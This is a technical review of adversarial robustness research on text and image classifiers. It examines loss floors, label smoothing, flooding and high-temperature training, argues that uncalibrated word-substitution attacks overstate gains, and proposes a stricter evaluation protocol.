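Researchers can create the illusion of robustness by accident. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in an adversarial training method that rescales every gradient to the same length. The method appeared to reach 56.5% under TextFooler, but it reached only 18.4% after calibration. Adding the same rescaling to ordinary fine-tuning gave 47.2% before calibration and 18.8% after. Rescaling stops the gradient of a whole batch from fading as the loss falls, yet in ordinary fine-tuning it added only one point of real robustness. This fits the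 idea that the relative decline of easy examples' gradients matters more than the absolute decline.

### What this means for loss floors

A loss floor of 0.2 targets a confidence of about 82%, and two-class smoothing of 0.8 targets 60%. Both are far from the extremes where rounding disrupts the attack, so a uniform drop in confidence can't explain the reported gains on SST-2 and QQP, which have two classes.

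Smoothing moves a model towards underconfidence, but on Rotten Tomatoes even extreme underconfidence added only three points under TextFooler. Ordinary fine-tuning, with its near-zero loss, is closer to the overconfident end, where the false gain is large. This could inflate the ordinary model's score, which would make the comparison understate the benefit of a floor. The effect seems very small in practice, since accuracy went from 17.82% to 17.80% when Raina and colleagues calibrated the attack on their ordinary DeBERTa.

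Training with a floor not only rescales the scores but also pushes many examples towards the same score gap. A model could learn to give nearly that gap to any text that looks positive. Suppose it gives a review a gap of 0.40, and deleting any one word leaves the gap between 0.39 and 0.41, with the small changes unrelated to how much the word matters. TextFooler would then rank the words by meaningless fluctuations. Changing the temperature doesn't change that ranking, so a calibrated attack would fail in the same way. A robust model would also barely respond to single deletions. To distinguish it from this model, an evaluator has to find altered sentences without relying on this model's confidence.

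The results on AG News need the most caution. Zheng and colleagues' floors gave by far their largest gain on this dataset, where underconfidence alone nearly doubled DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler and overconfidence nearly tripled it. With four topics, smoothing of 0.8 sets a target gap of only 0.7 between the correct topic's score and each of the others, so the attack depends more on the average score of the other topics. This smoothing is far milder than the extremes that Raina and colleagues tested, and nobody has measured how large its effect is.

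Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reports a calibrated attack. Both used three attacks, but agreement between them is weak evidence of real robustness because all three rely on the model's confidence. Overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy by between 37 and 46 points under three attacks. Liu and colleagues also report that the number of queries TextFooler made per sentence on SST-2 rose from 112 to 150. But a search that goes wrong also uses more queries, so the increase doesn't show whether the model is really more robust.

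### A higher temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also found a change to training whose benefit survives calibration. They divide the scores by a large temperature during training, not just afterwards. With two classes and a score gap m, an example then pulls on that gap with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m/T}}$$

The factor 1/T is the same for every example, and they also rescale the gradients, which removes it. The second factor keeps the easy examples influential when T is large. An example with a gap of 7 has only 0.2% as much influence as one with a gap of zero at T = 1, but 98% as much at T = 200.

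This comes close to meeting the requirements of the argument for loss floors. It is arguably a cleaner test of continued learning than flooding, because the easy examples keep pushing the weights in the same direction, with no ascent steps to cancel the descent steps.

On Rotten Tomatoes, training at T = 200 raised DeBERTa's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Without calibration, the measured accuracy under attack would have been 56.6%, because high-temperature training makes the score gaps very large and leaves the model extremely overconfident at the normal temperature. Only about eight points of the apparent gain were real. BERT and RoBERTa each gained about six points at T = 100.

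The gains on other datasets were mostly smaller. The table shows DeBERTa's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler at the normal training temperature and at the best of the higher temperatures. The task in CoLA is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Dataset | T = 1 | Best higher temperature | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8 | 26.8 | −1.0 |
| MRPC | 38.8 | 43.9 | +0.8 |
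| CoLA | 5.4 | 9.2 | +0.5 |
| QNLI | 20.7 | 23.5 | −0.2 |
| Tweets | 6.5 | 11.8 | −7.1 |
| AG News | 29.5 | 29.1 | 0.0 |

Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, and the standard deviation between runs was often two to five points. On AG News, real robustness fell as the temperature rose, to 23.5% at T = 20. With only 10,000 of the training stories, a higher temperature raised real robustness from 32.3% to 38.3%. The researchers don't know why the full dataset gives a different result. This makes the very large gains from loss floors on AG News seem even stranger, although those came from BERT.

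One result favours the idea that the method works by keeping the gradient from vanishing for longer. If ordinary training merely needed more time to learn robust features, running it for longer should help, but doubling it from five epochs to ten left calibrated accuracy under TextFooler at 18.8%. Accuracy under the other three attacks rose by between one and two and a half points. Ten epochs on this dataset come to about 10,700 updates, so for fine-tuning of this length, the result fits better with ordinary training being prevented from learning robust features than with it learning them slowly.

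Raina and colleagues suggest two other explanations. A high temperature may push the classes' scores further apart, so that the attack has to change them by more, or it may flatten the loss surface. The first explanation is incomplete, because multiplying all the scores by 100 would also push them apart without making any sentence harder to attack. To make attacks harder, the scores have to change relative to one another. Flattening remains possible, and no experiment has yet separated its effect from that of continued learning. Either way, the real gain on Rotten Tomatoes is about eight points, compared with the 40 points that Zheng and colleagues report for a floor on SST-2.

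### Independent tests of smoothing and flooding

Gains that vary between attacks can be a sign that smoothing is hindering the attacks' search for adversarial examples. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks without making a network reliably robust. Yang, Dan and colleagues found something similar for text in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT with smoothing of 0.45 on every example and attacked 1,000 test examples per dataset. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they used SemAttack, which has access to the model's gradients. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each attack overturned, without and with smoothing. Yelp consists of restaurant reviews, and SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

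| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |
| Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |

Smoothing helped in every case, but most against SemAttack, which uses gradients. On Yelp, SemAttack fooled the smoothed model on 36% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, while TextFooler, which uses less information, fooled it on 93%. The attacks have different rules for which words they may use, so the comparison isn't exact. But TextFooler's success shows that most of those reviews had adversarial versions, so the smaller gains measured with TextFooler are the safer guide to real robustness.

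Those gains are much smaller than Zheng and colleagues'. Converted to accuracy under attack, they amount to a rise from about 3% to 10% on SST-2 and from 11% to 21% on AG News for Yang and colleagues' BERT. Zheng and colleagues reached 47.3% and 79.4%. They used stronger smoothing, and only on robust examples. The stronger smoothing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues found no further improvement against BAE when they raised smoothing above 0.45.

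Smoothing also helped less on text from a new source. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on MR and tested it on SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 90.9% with or without smoothing. If smoothing had taught the model features robust to synonyms, some of the benefit should have carried over, since both datasets are film reviews.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested Flooding-X as well as smoothing, using four models on six datasets. The largest model, BGE-M3, has 567 million parameters. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, first with standard fine-tuning and then with Flooding-X, for the four datasets where they tested every model. SciTail, like SNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

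| Model | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.6 → 11.6 | 3.9 → 5.4 | 2.3 → 7.5 | 44.5 → 49.6 |
| RoBERTa | 7.8 → 5.4 | 6.8 → 7.8 | 6.1 → 4.8 | 42.8 → 43.3 |
| DeBERTa | 8.6 → 7.4 | 9.9 → 6.7 | 3.0 → 3.3 | 47.0 → 46.3 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.6 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 4.2 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 45.0 → 48.9 |

BERT gained between one and five points everywhere but lost up to two points of clean accuracy. The other models showed no consistent gain. Wang and Lin are thus a second independent team, after Zhu and Rao, that could not reproduce anything close to the 24-point gain Liu and colleagues reported on SST-2. But the tests differ in ways that may matter. Wang and Lin trained on 6,920 sentences from SST-2 instead of 67,000 phrases and sentences, and for four epochs instead of ten. They don't list their flood levels.

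They blame the fact that flooding treats all examples alike. That criticism doesn't rule out a floor on selected examples, which they didn't test. Label smoothing of up to 0.5 did somewhat better than flooding and raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 to 12.3%, close to the figure from Yang and colleagues.

The benchmark's most striking result is for high-temperature training, which raised BERT from 6.6% to 41.6% on SST-2 and from 2.3% to 41.6% on MRPC. But Wang and Lin ran the attacks at default settings and report no calibration, although they cite the work that recommends it. With calibration, Raina and colleagues found a gain of at most about five points on MRPC, so much of the benchmark's gain is probably not real robustness. Wang and Lin's evaluation is otherwise better than usual, because they attacked whole test sets instead of samples of 800 or 1,000.

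### Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning

Also, accuracy under attack measures robustness only if the right answer stays the same when words change. Yang and colleagues report that changing "at once half-baked and overheated" to "at once warm and overheated" fooled ordinary BERT but not the smoothed model. "Half-baked" is an insult and "warm" is usually praise, so a reader might well judge the new phrase less negative. Ordinary BERT therefore didn't clearly make a mistake when it changed its answer, and the smoothed model may have kept its answer because it ignored the word.

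The share of altered texts whose correct label has changed roughly limits how much of a measured gain could be spurious. Jin and colleagues' human judges gave altered film reviews a different label 8% of the time. At that rate, about seven of the 86 points that ordinary BERT lost to TextFooler in Zheng and colleagues' test did not come from mistakes. That is enough to cast doubt on a gain of five points, but not to explain a gain of 40.

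The quality of the altered text can also differ between the models being compared. Successful TextFooler attacks on the smoothed model had lower similarity to the original sentences (0.779, compared with 0.800), slightly more grammatical errors, and wording that a language model scored as less natural. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the smoothed model is harder to attack. The results fit that view, but a badly guided search would also make unnecessary changes before causing an error. If later word swaps distort the meaning more, some of the smoothed model's errors may be reasonable given what the altered sentences mean.

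### A protocol for testing a loss floor

A convincing test would compare standard fine-tuning, a floor on the robust examples and a floor on an equal number of random examples, as follows:

1. **Calibrate the attack on every model.** Report each model's average confidence on clean and altered text. Run the attack at several temperatures, keep the most damaging one on validation data, and score the resulting sentences on the original model. With two classes it is simpler to give the attack the score gap itself, which avoids the rounding. With more classes, use the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival.

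2. **Transfer altered sentences from other models.** Attack ordinary models and separately trained models with the same floor, then try all the resulting sentences on the model under test. Count a test example as robust only if it survives both these and the direct attack. Transfer from an ordinary model is too weak on its own. The overconfident adversarial training method in Raina and colleagues' experiments still scored 52.5% on TextFooler sentences made for ordinary DeBERTa, although its calibrated accuracy was 18.4%.

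3. **Search some short sentences without using confidence.** With ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, there are 500 single swaps and about 112,000 double swaps. One graphics card could try them all for a hundred sentences. If the floored model resists TextFooler but not this search, the gain is an illusion.

4. **Train each model from at least five random starts.** Choose the flood level on validation data, fix it before testing, and report the spread. With high-temperature training, calibrated accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs, more than half the size of the gain.

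5. **Ask people to label the successful attacks.** Take a hundred from each model, hide which model they came from, and drop those whose right answer has changed. Report the accuracy for each class separately as well, in case a model survives only by falling back on one answer.

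## Loss floors in adversarial training, and whether easy or hard examples do the harm

Adversarial training attacks each example before the network learns from it. The network can still learn to fit the attacked examples, even though the attacks should keep the loss on easy ones up, and its robustness on new data then gets worse. Several teams have used loss floors or similar rules to prevent this. They disagree about which examples these rules should apply to, and one team's answer is nearly the opposite of Zheng and colleagues'.

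### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Soon after they cut the learning rate at epoch 100, the network's error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives the percentage of attacked test images that the network got wrong. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

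| Dataset | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Ordinary training seldom does this much damage. Test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so researchers tend to train for as long as they can. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually in adversarial training, the error curves became smoother but still turned upwards.

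The simplest remedy is early stopping. With it, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a more complex method that balances clean accuracy against robustness (43.2% error against 43.4%). Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and only training with additional unlabelled images sometimes did better. Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, so 43.2% is slightly optimistic. It is still the right standard for a loss floor, because a floor that only beats the overfitted final network may be no better than early stopping.

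### Flooding an adversarially trained language model

Zhu and Rao looked for robust overfitting in BERT. They trained it on SST-2 with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten perturbation steps, and tracked the loss on attacked sentences for 100 epochs. The loss fell to nearly zero on the training set within a few epochs, but on the test set it rose from early on, without the brief improvement that image networks show after the learning rate drops.

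Zhu and Rao then attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. The FreeLB and TAVAT models still classified almost all of them correctly, so they hadn't just memorised the perturbations they saw in training. But their accuracy fell sharply once the attack took more than ten steps. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models had overfitted both the sentences and the attack.

Two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay, did little to stop the test loss under attack from rising. With dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the loss still rose at rates of up to 0.4. At rates of 0.7 or more it fell, but only because the model had become too poor to be useful. Weight decay either had almost no effect or, at high strengths, reduced accuracy under attack.

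Flooding worked better. With a flood level of 0.1, the test loss under attack stayed low and stopped rising for all three methods, and accuracy under the embedding attack improved. When Zhu and Rao varied the flood level with FreeLB, 0.2 gave the lowest test loss. The gain in accuracy is the more important result, because a lower test loss could just mean that the model is less confident in its mistakes.

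They also found that, at higher flood levels, the model no longer classified every attacked training sentence correctly. An uphill step on a batch mostly unlearns its hard examples, so the sentences it misclassified were probably the hard ones. Flooding may then have helped by keeping the model from memorising hard examples, with little effect on the easy ones.

The improvement mostly disappears when the attacker swaps words. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on SST-2 and DeBERTa on AG News.

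| Adversarial training method | SST-2, without flooding | SST-2, with flooding | AG News, without flooding | AG News, with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.6 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.3 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT a little and made TAVAT worse on both datasets. Each figure comes from one training run, and the half-point gain for InfoBERT on SST-2 amounts to four sentences. (There may also be a slip in the AG News results, because the clean accuracy for TAVAT with flooding is 93.58%, the same to two decimals as on SST-2.)

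The problem is partly that the two attacks measure very different things. FreeLB's accuracy on SST-2 was around 80% when the attack perturbed embeddings and 9% when it swapped words. A model can overfit less to the former attack and remain almost defenceless against the latter. Zhu and Rao acknowledge this, but they don't explain the poor result with TAVAT. Flooding without adversarial training also failed in their experiments, so their results support a loss floor only as a defence against the kind of perturbation that the model trained on.

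### Examples with a small adversarial loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, started from the fact that robust overfitting appears only under strong attacks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. Under weak attacks, most training images had a small loss and robustness didn't decline. Under strong attacks, robustness did decline, and some images had a small loss while many others had a large one. Either group could have caused the decline, so they fixed the limit at 8/255 and removed each group in turn.

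Removing the large-loss images left robust overfitting as obvious as before, while removing the small-loss images eliminated it. The two tests weren't quite symmetrical, because Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep training stable, and small-loss images from the beginning. Still, the results suggest that difficult images aren't the whole problem.

They next divided the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting.

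Yu and colleagues explain this by the strength of the attack. As the network becomes more robust, a perturbation of the same size affects it less, until some of the attacked images are too easy for adversarial training and do harm. If so, the images that were easy all along should do the most harm, since the attack has been too weak for them the longest. In their own experiment, however, these images did comparatively little harm. Images seem to do more harm when the network fits them late and suddenly.

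The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is a floor on the adversarial loss of each example, which they call minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT):

$$\ell'_i = \begin{cases} \ell_i & \text{if } \ell_i \ge \ell_{\min} \\ S(\ell_i) & \text{if } \ell_i < \ell_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the attacked version of example *i*, and S is any adjustment that raises it. If S returned zero, the rule would delete the small-loss examples, and with $\ell_{\min}$ at zero it would be standard adversarial training. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, so Yu and colleagues keep the small-loss examples and make them harder. One version of MLCAT rescales their loss. The other shifts the network's parameters to raise the loss on those examples, much like the trial step uphill in SAM. They report that both versions eliminated robust overfitting and made the networks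 more robust.

The version with shifted parameters does seem to keep the loss from falling very low. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way for 200 epochs, after which the network gave the correct label of a training image an average probability of only about 0.4. Only 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.92, a far higher floor than the 0.2 that Zheng and colleagues used for text. Adding the ordinary loss on unaltered images brought more examples to a small loss, raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

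It's less certain that the floor causes the benefit, because shifting the parameters uphill also steers a network towards flatter regions of the loss surface. Zhu and Rao mention in their review of earlier work that weight perturbation was already used to improve robustness on test data before anyone combined it with a threshold on the loss.

### Over-memorisation

In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues looked for the same sudden fitting in training without attacks. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epoch 150. The proportion of training images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%, and at about the same time a gap opened between training and test accuracy. They then removed images with a loss below 0.2 from the rest of training and compared the final test errors.

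| Images removed after the learning rate dropped | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84 |
| All with a loss below 0.2 | 4.63 |
| Only those already below 0.2 before the drop | 5.57 |
| Only those that fell below 0.2 after it | 4.42 |

Removing the late images improved the network's test performance slightly, by about 42 images in 10,000. The loss on the removed images rose by only 0.01, so the network retained them without further training. Lin and colleagues include this persistent memory in what they call over-memorisation.

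Removing the early images, which are the easy examples, raised the error by 0.73 points, a larger change than the improvement from removing the late ones. So in ordinary training, easy examples evidently remain useful long after the network has fitted them and their gradients have become small, even if only to prevent it from forgetting what it learned from them. The experiment measured clean accuracy, so it can't show whether the same images were still helping the network learn robust features.

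Lin and colleagues see the same pattern in robust overfitting and in catastrophic overfitting, where the accuracy of a network adversarially trained with single-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero under multi-step attacks. In both cases, accuracy falls when the number of confidently fitted examples jumps. Their remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization, finds examples whose loss on the unaltered image is below a threshold and either removes them or transforms them further to make them harder.

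In multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, removal raised final accuracy under PGD from 45.2% to 52.5%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, from 42.7% to 32.9%. Because AutoAttack is more reliable than PGD, the drop shows that the network did not become more robust. More likely, it became harder for PGD to search. Lin and colleagues suggest that removal may throw away useful information, which could explain the fall under AutoAttack but not the rise under PGD.

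The threshold was also very high for a measure of overconfidence. It was 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so the rule removed any image whose correct label had a probability above 0.22.

Transforming the images worked better. Adding this method to RandAugment, a standard set of random image transformations, raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 46.6%. Accuracy at the best epoch was 48.4% with or without it. The method therefore reduced the decline after the best epoch, but early stopping would have done at least as well.

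In an earlier ablation, Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images in much the same way, and robust overfitting disappeared. If removing such images can inflate accuracy under PGD by seven points while real robustness falls, as these results suggest, the earlier finding needs to hold under a stronger attack to be convincing.

### Hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee and colleagues instead blame hard examples. They score a training image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies the unaltered image during training.

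Their first theorem concerns a linear classifier and two correctly classified examples, one close to the decision boundary and one far from it. An attack that moves both towards the boundary by the same amount increases the closer example's gradient by more. If the attack reduces each margin by 1, the gradient from an easy example with a margin of 5 rises from 0.007 to 0.018, while the gradient from a hard example with a margin of 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50. Adversarial training therefore gives hard examples even more influence on each update than they have in ordinary training.

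Lee and colleagues prove two further theorems that explain why this would be harmful. They take the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues and add a third kind of feature, which they call a memorisation feature. It identifies particular hard examples, survives the attack on the training set, and is fragile on new data. Only normal examples have the task's one robust feature. In this setting, adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on new examples of both kinds. It can raise clean accuracy, because the classifier does better on unaltered hard examples. Much of this follows from the assumption that hard examples have no robust feature, so how well the theorems explain the harm depends on the evidence for that assumption.

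Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' test accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 19.9 | 8.7 |

In ordinary training the two sets were almost equally useful, so the hard images can't mostly be mislabelled. In adversarial training the hard images were useless, because the network's accuracy under attack was below the 10% it would get by guessing. At least for images, this supports the premise that easy examples carry the robust features. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that training on the non-robust half of SST-2 gave good clean accuracy but very little robustness.

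Another experiment measured memorisation almost as Feldman defines it. An adversarially trained network could classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack if they were in its training set, and none of them if they weren't. The 5,000 easiest images kept a substantial accuracy even when the network had never seen them. (Some of the contrast comes from the selection, because the hardest images are by definition the ones that networks tend to get wrong.)

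Removing 10,000 of the 50,000 training images gives the most direct comparison. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under attack after adversarial training.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3 | 49.7 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7 | 53.4 |

Removing the easy images lowered robustness by two points without lowering clean accuracy. Removing the hard ones raised robustness by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so the hard images are not simply bad data. The network seems to learn fragile features from them that help it on unaltered images, which is the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described. Removing the hard images helped less against weaker attacks, and robustness began to fall again once Lee and colleagues had removed more than about a fifth of the training set.

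The learning curves are consistent with this. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit the attacked hard images, and its robust accuracy on the test set started to fall. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed.

### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Removing hard images lowers clean accuracy, so Lee and colleagues tried smoothing the labels of those images instead. With a target of 0.9 for the correct label, smoothing the hard images' labels raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the images did, and lowered clean accuracy less. Smoothing the easy images' labels lowered robust accuracy.

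That last result is the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found in standard fine-tuning, where smoothing the robust half of SST-2 helped far more than smoothing the non-robust half.

Lee and colleagues' final method gives every example its own target, so there is no need to decide where hard examples begin:

$$\text{target}_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the example's difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest. The wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. With λ = 0.6, for instance, the easiest image has a target of 1, an image halfway along the scale has 0.8, and the hardest has 0.6. These targets act as floors of 0, 0.22 and 0.51 on the ordinary loss, so the easiest examples have no floor, much as in AdaFlood.

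The method measures difficulty over the first 90 epochs and then applies the new targets. Lee and colleagues compared it with removing the hardest 10% of images and with uniform smoothing, which gave every image the method's average amount of smoothing. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy under adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than PGD. STL-10 is another set of small photographs.

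| Dataset | Adversarial training alone | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| SVHN | 35.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 42.0 |
| STL-10 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 34.8 |

Smoothing by difficulty was best on all four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Uniform smoothing is a good control because it lowers the targets by the same amount overall. It helped less, and made results worse on STL-10, which suggests that the benefit depends on which examples have the floor.

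The SVHN result again shows why the choice of attack matters. Under PGD, smoothing by difficulty appeared to raise accuracy by nearly 24 points, from 52.9% to 76.5%, but under the stronger attack the gain was 6.8 points. These are probably the best-measured results for loss floors that depend on the choice of examples, and the real gains are about 1.5 to 7 points.

### Whether the accounts conflict

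"Easy" has meant something different in nearly every one of these studies, as has the kind of training.

| Study | How it ranks examples | Training | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Average loss under perturbation over ten epochs of ordinary training | Standard fine-tuning on text | Examples with the lowest loss |
| Yu and colleagues | Loss on the attacked image at the current update | Adversarial, on images | Examples with a low loss |
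| Lin and colleagues | Loss on the unaltered image at the current update | Ordinary and adversarial, on images | Examples with a low loss |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistakes on the unaltered image over many epochs | Adversarial, on images | Examples with the most mistakes |

The dispute between Yu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues may be largely about timing. For example, an odd picture of a truck that the network misclassifies for most of the first 100 epochs is a hard example on Lee and colleagues' scale. When the learning rate drops, the network memorises the picture, and the loss on its attacked version falls below the threshold. Yu and colleagues would now count it as a small-loss example, and as one of those that reach small loss late and do most of the harm. Both methods would hold it back. Both teams also found that the examples the network fitted early do little or no harm.

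This reading doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues found that robust overfitting continued after they removed the large-loss images at epoch 100. The hard images should still have a large adversarial loss at that point, so removing them should have prevented most of the later overfitting. Hard examples may be only part of the cause, which would fit the modest 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues gained by removing 10,000 of them. Or perhaps the network then memorises images of middling difficulty late in training instead. Checking how many of the late small-loss images are among the 10,000 hardest would help to find out, and it needs only one training run.

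Zheng and colleagues' prescription is harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues' robust instances are nearly all easy and fitted early, and both image studies would leave such examples alone. The difference in training could explain the conflict. In adversarial training, once the network has fitted an easy image, the attack pushes the loss back up by searching for a new perturbation. The attack already acts as a floor, so lowering the image's target as well only weakens the useful things the network learns from it. In standard fine-tuning, nothing pushes the loss on "a good time" back up, so a floor might be worth having.

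The difference in measurements is another possible reason. Zheng and colleagues used attacks guided by the model's uncalibrated confidence, whereas Lee and colleagues checked their networks with an attack designed to be hard to fool. If the training matters, a floor on robust phrases should stop helping when BERT trains with FreeLB, and a floor on easy images should start helping when an image network trains without attacks. If the measurement matters, the gain on robust phrases should shrink under a better attack, even with standard fine-tuning. No published experiment seems to have tested both choices of examples under both kinds of training.

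### Starting without attacks

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) began adversarial training with a period of ordinary training, which usually helped. This suggests that fitting unaltered examples early does not block the learning of robust features.

They fine-tuned six pretrained image models on five datasets and found that the usual approach, which attacks the images at full strength from the first epoch, can stop a model from learning the task at all. With attacks of up to 4/255, the Swin model took about 10 epochs to start learning Caltech, a set of everyday objects, and more than 30 to start on Aircraft, where the classes look very similar. Models that took longer to start learning performed worse at the end of training.

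Their alternative, epsilon-scheduling, changes the strength of the attack over 50 epochs. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the full strength, the strength at epoch *t* is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < 12 \\ \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon_g & \text{if } 12 \le t < 37 \\ \varepsilon_g & \text{if } t \ge 37 \end{cases}$$

On Aircraft, the most difficult case, clean accuracy reached 90% of its final value within twelve epochs. The model has therefore fitted the task long before the first attack. The table gives Swin's percentage accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255.

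| Dataset | Clean, fixed strength | Clean, scheduled | Under attack, fixed strength | Under attack, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 | 73.8 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| Cars | 60.2 | 84.7 | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Birds | 72.3 | 82.3 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| Caltech | 80.0 | 85.4 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| Dogs | 61.9 | 72.7 | 26.9 | 24.3 |

Clean accuracy improved for every model and dataset. Accuracy under attack improved in 21 of the 30 combinations at this strength, mostly where the fixed schedule had done badly, and in nearly all of them at 8/255. In the others, robustness fell by a few points but clean accuracy rose by more.

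This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim about early fitting. A dozen epochs of clean training did no lasting damage to these models' ability to learn robust features, and often it seems to have made that learning possible. A network can evidently build on the simple patterns it learns first to learn more robust ones.

It doesn't rule out the weaker version, in which a near-zero loss stops learning only while it lasts. Once the attacks begin, they raise the loss again and the gradients return. Ordinary fine-tuning has no second stage that does this. On this view, a loss floor and a delayed attack are two ways to keep learning from an example the model has already fitted, and the attack has the advantage of directly targeting the features that need to change.

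Some of Ngnawé and colleagues' other results suggest that early clean training also does some harm. During the first stage, the loss rose on attacked images while it fell on unaltered ones. Switching straight from no attack to full strength usually made accuracy collapse, and the model recovered only if the clean stage had been short, so the gradual increase matters as much as the late start. When the pretrained models were already robust, the schedule tended to reduce their final robustness. For a robust version of ConvNeXt on Aircraft, accuracy under attack was 62.0% with the fixed strength and 49.7% with the schedule. These models started with robust features, and the clean training apparently removed some of them.

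All of these experiments used images, so it is an open question which case is closer to BERT's. If pretraining has already given BERT robust features, fitting "a good time" early risks the kind of forgetting that Dong and colleagues tried to prevent.
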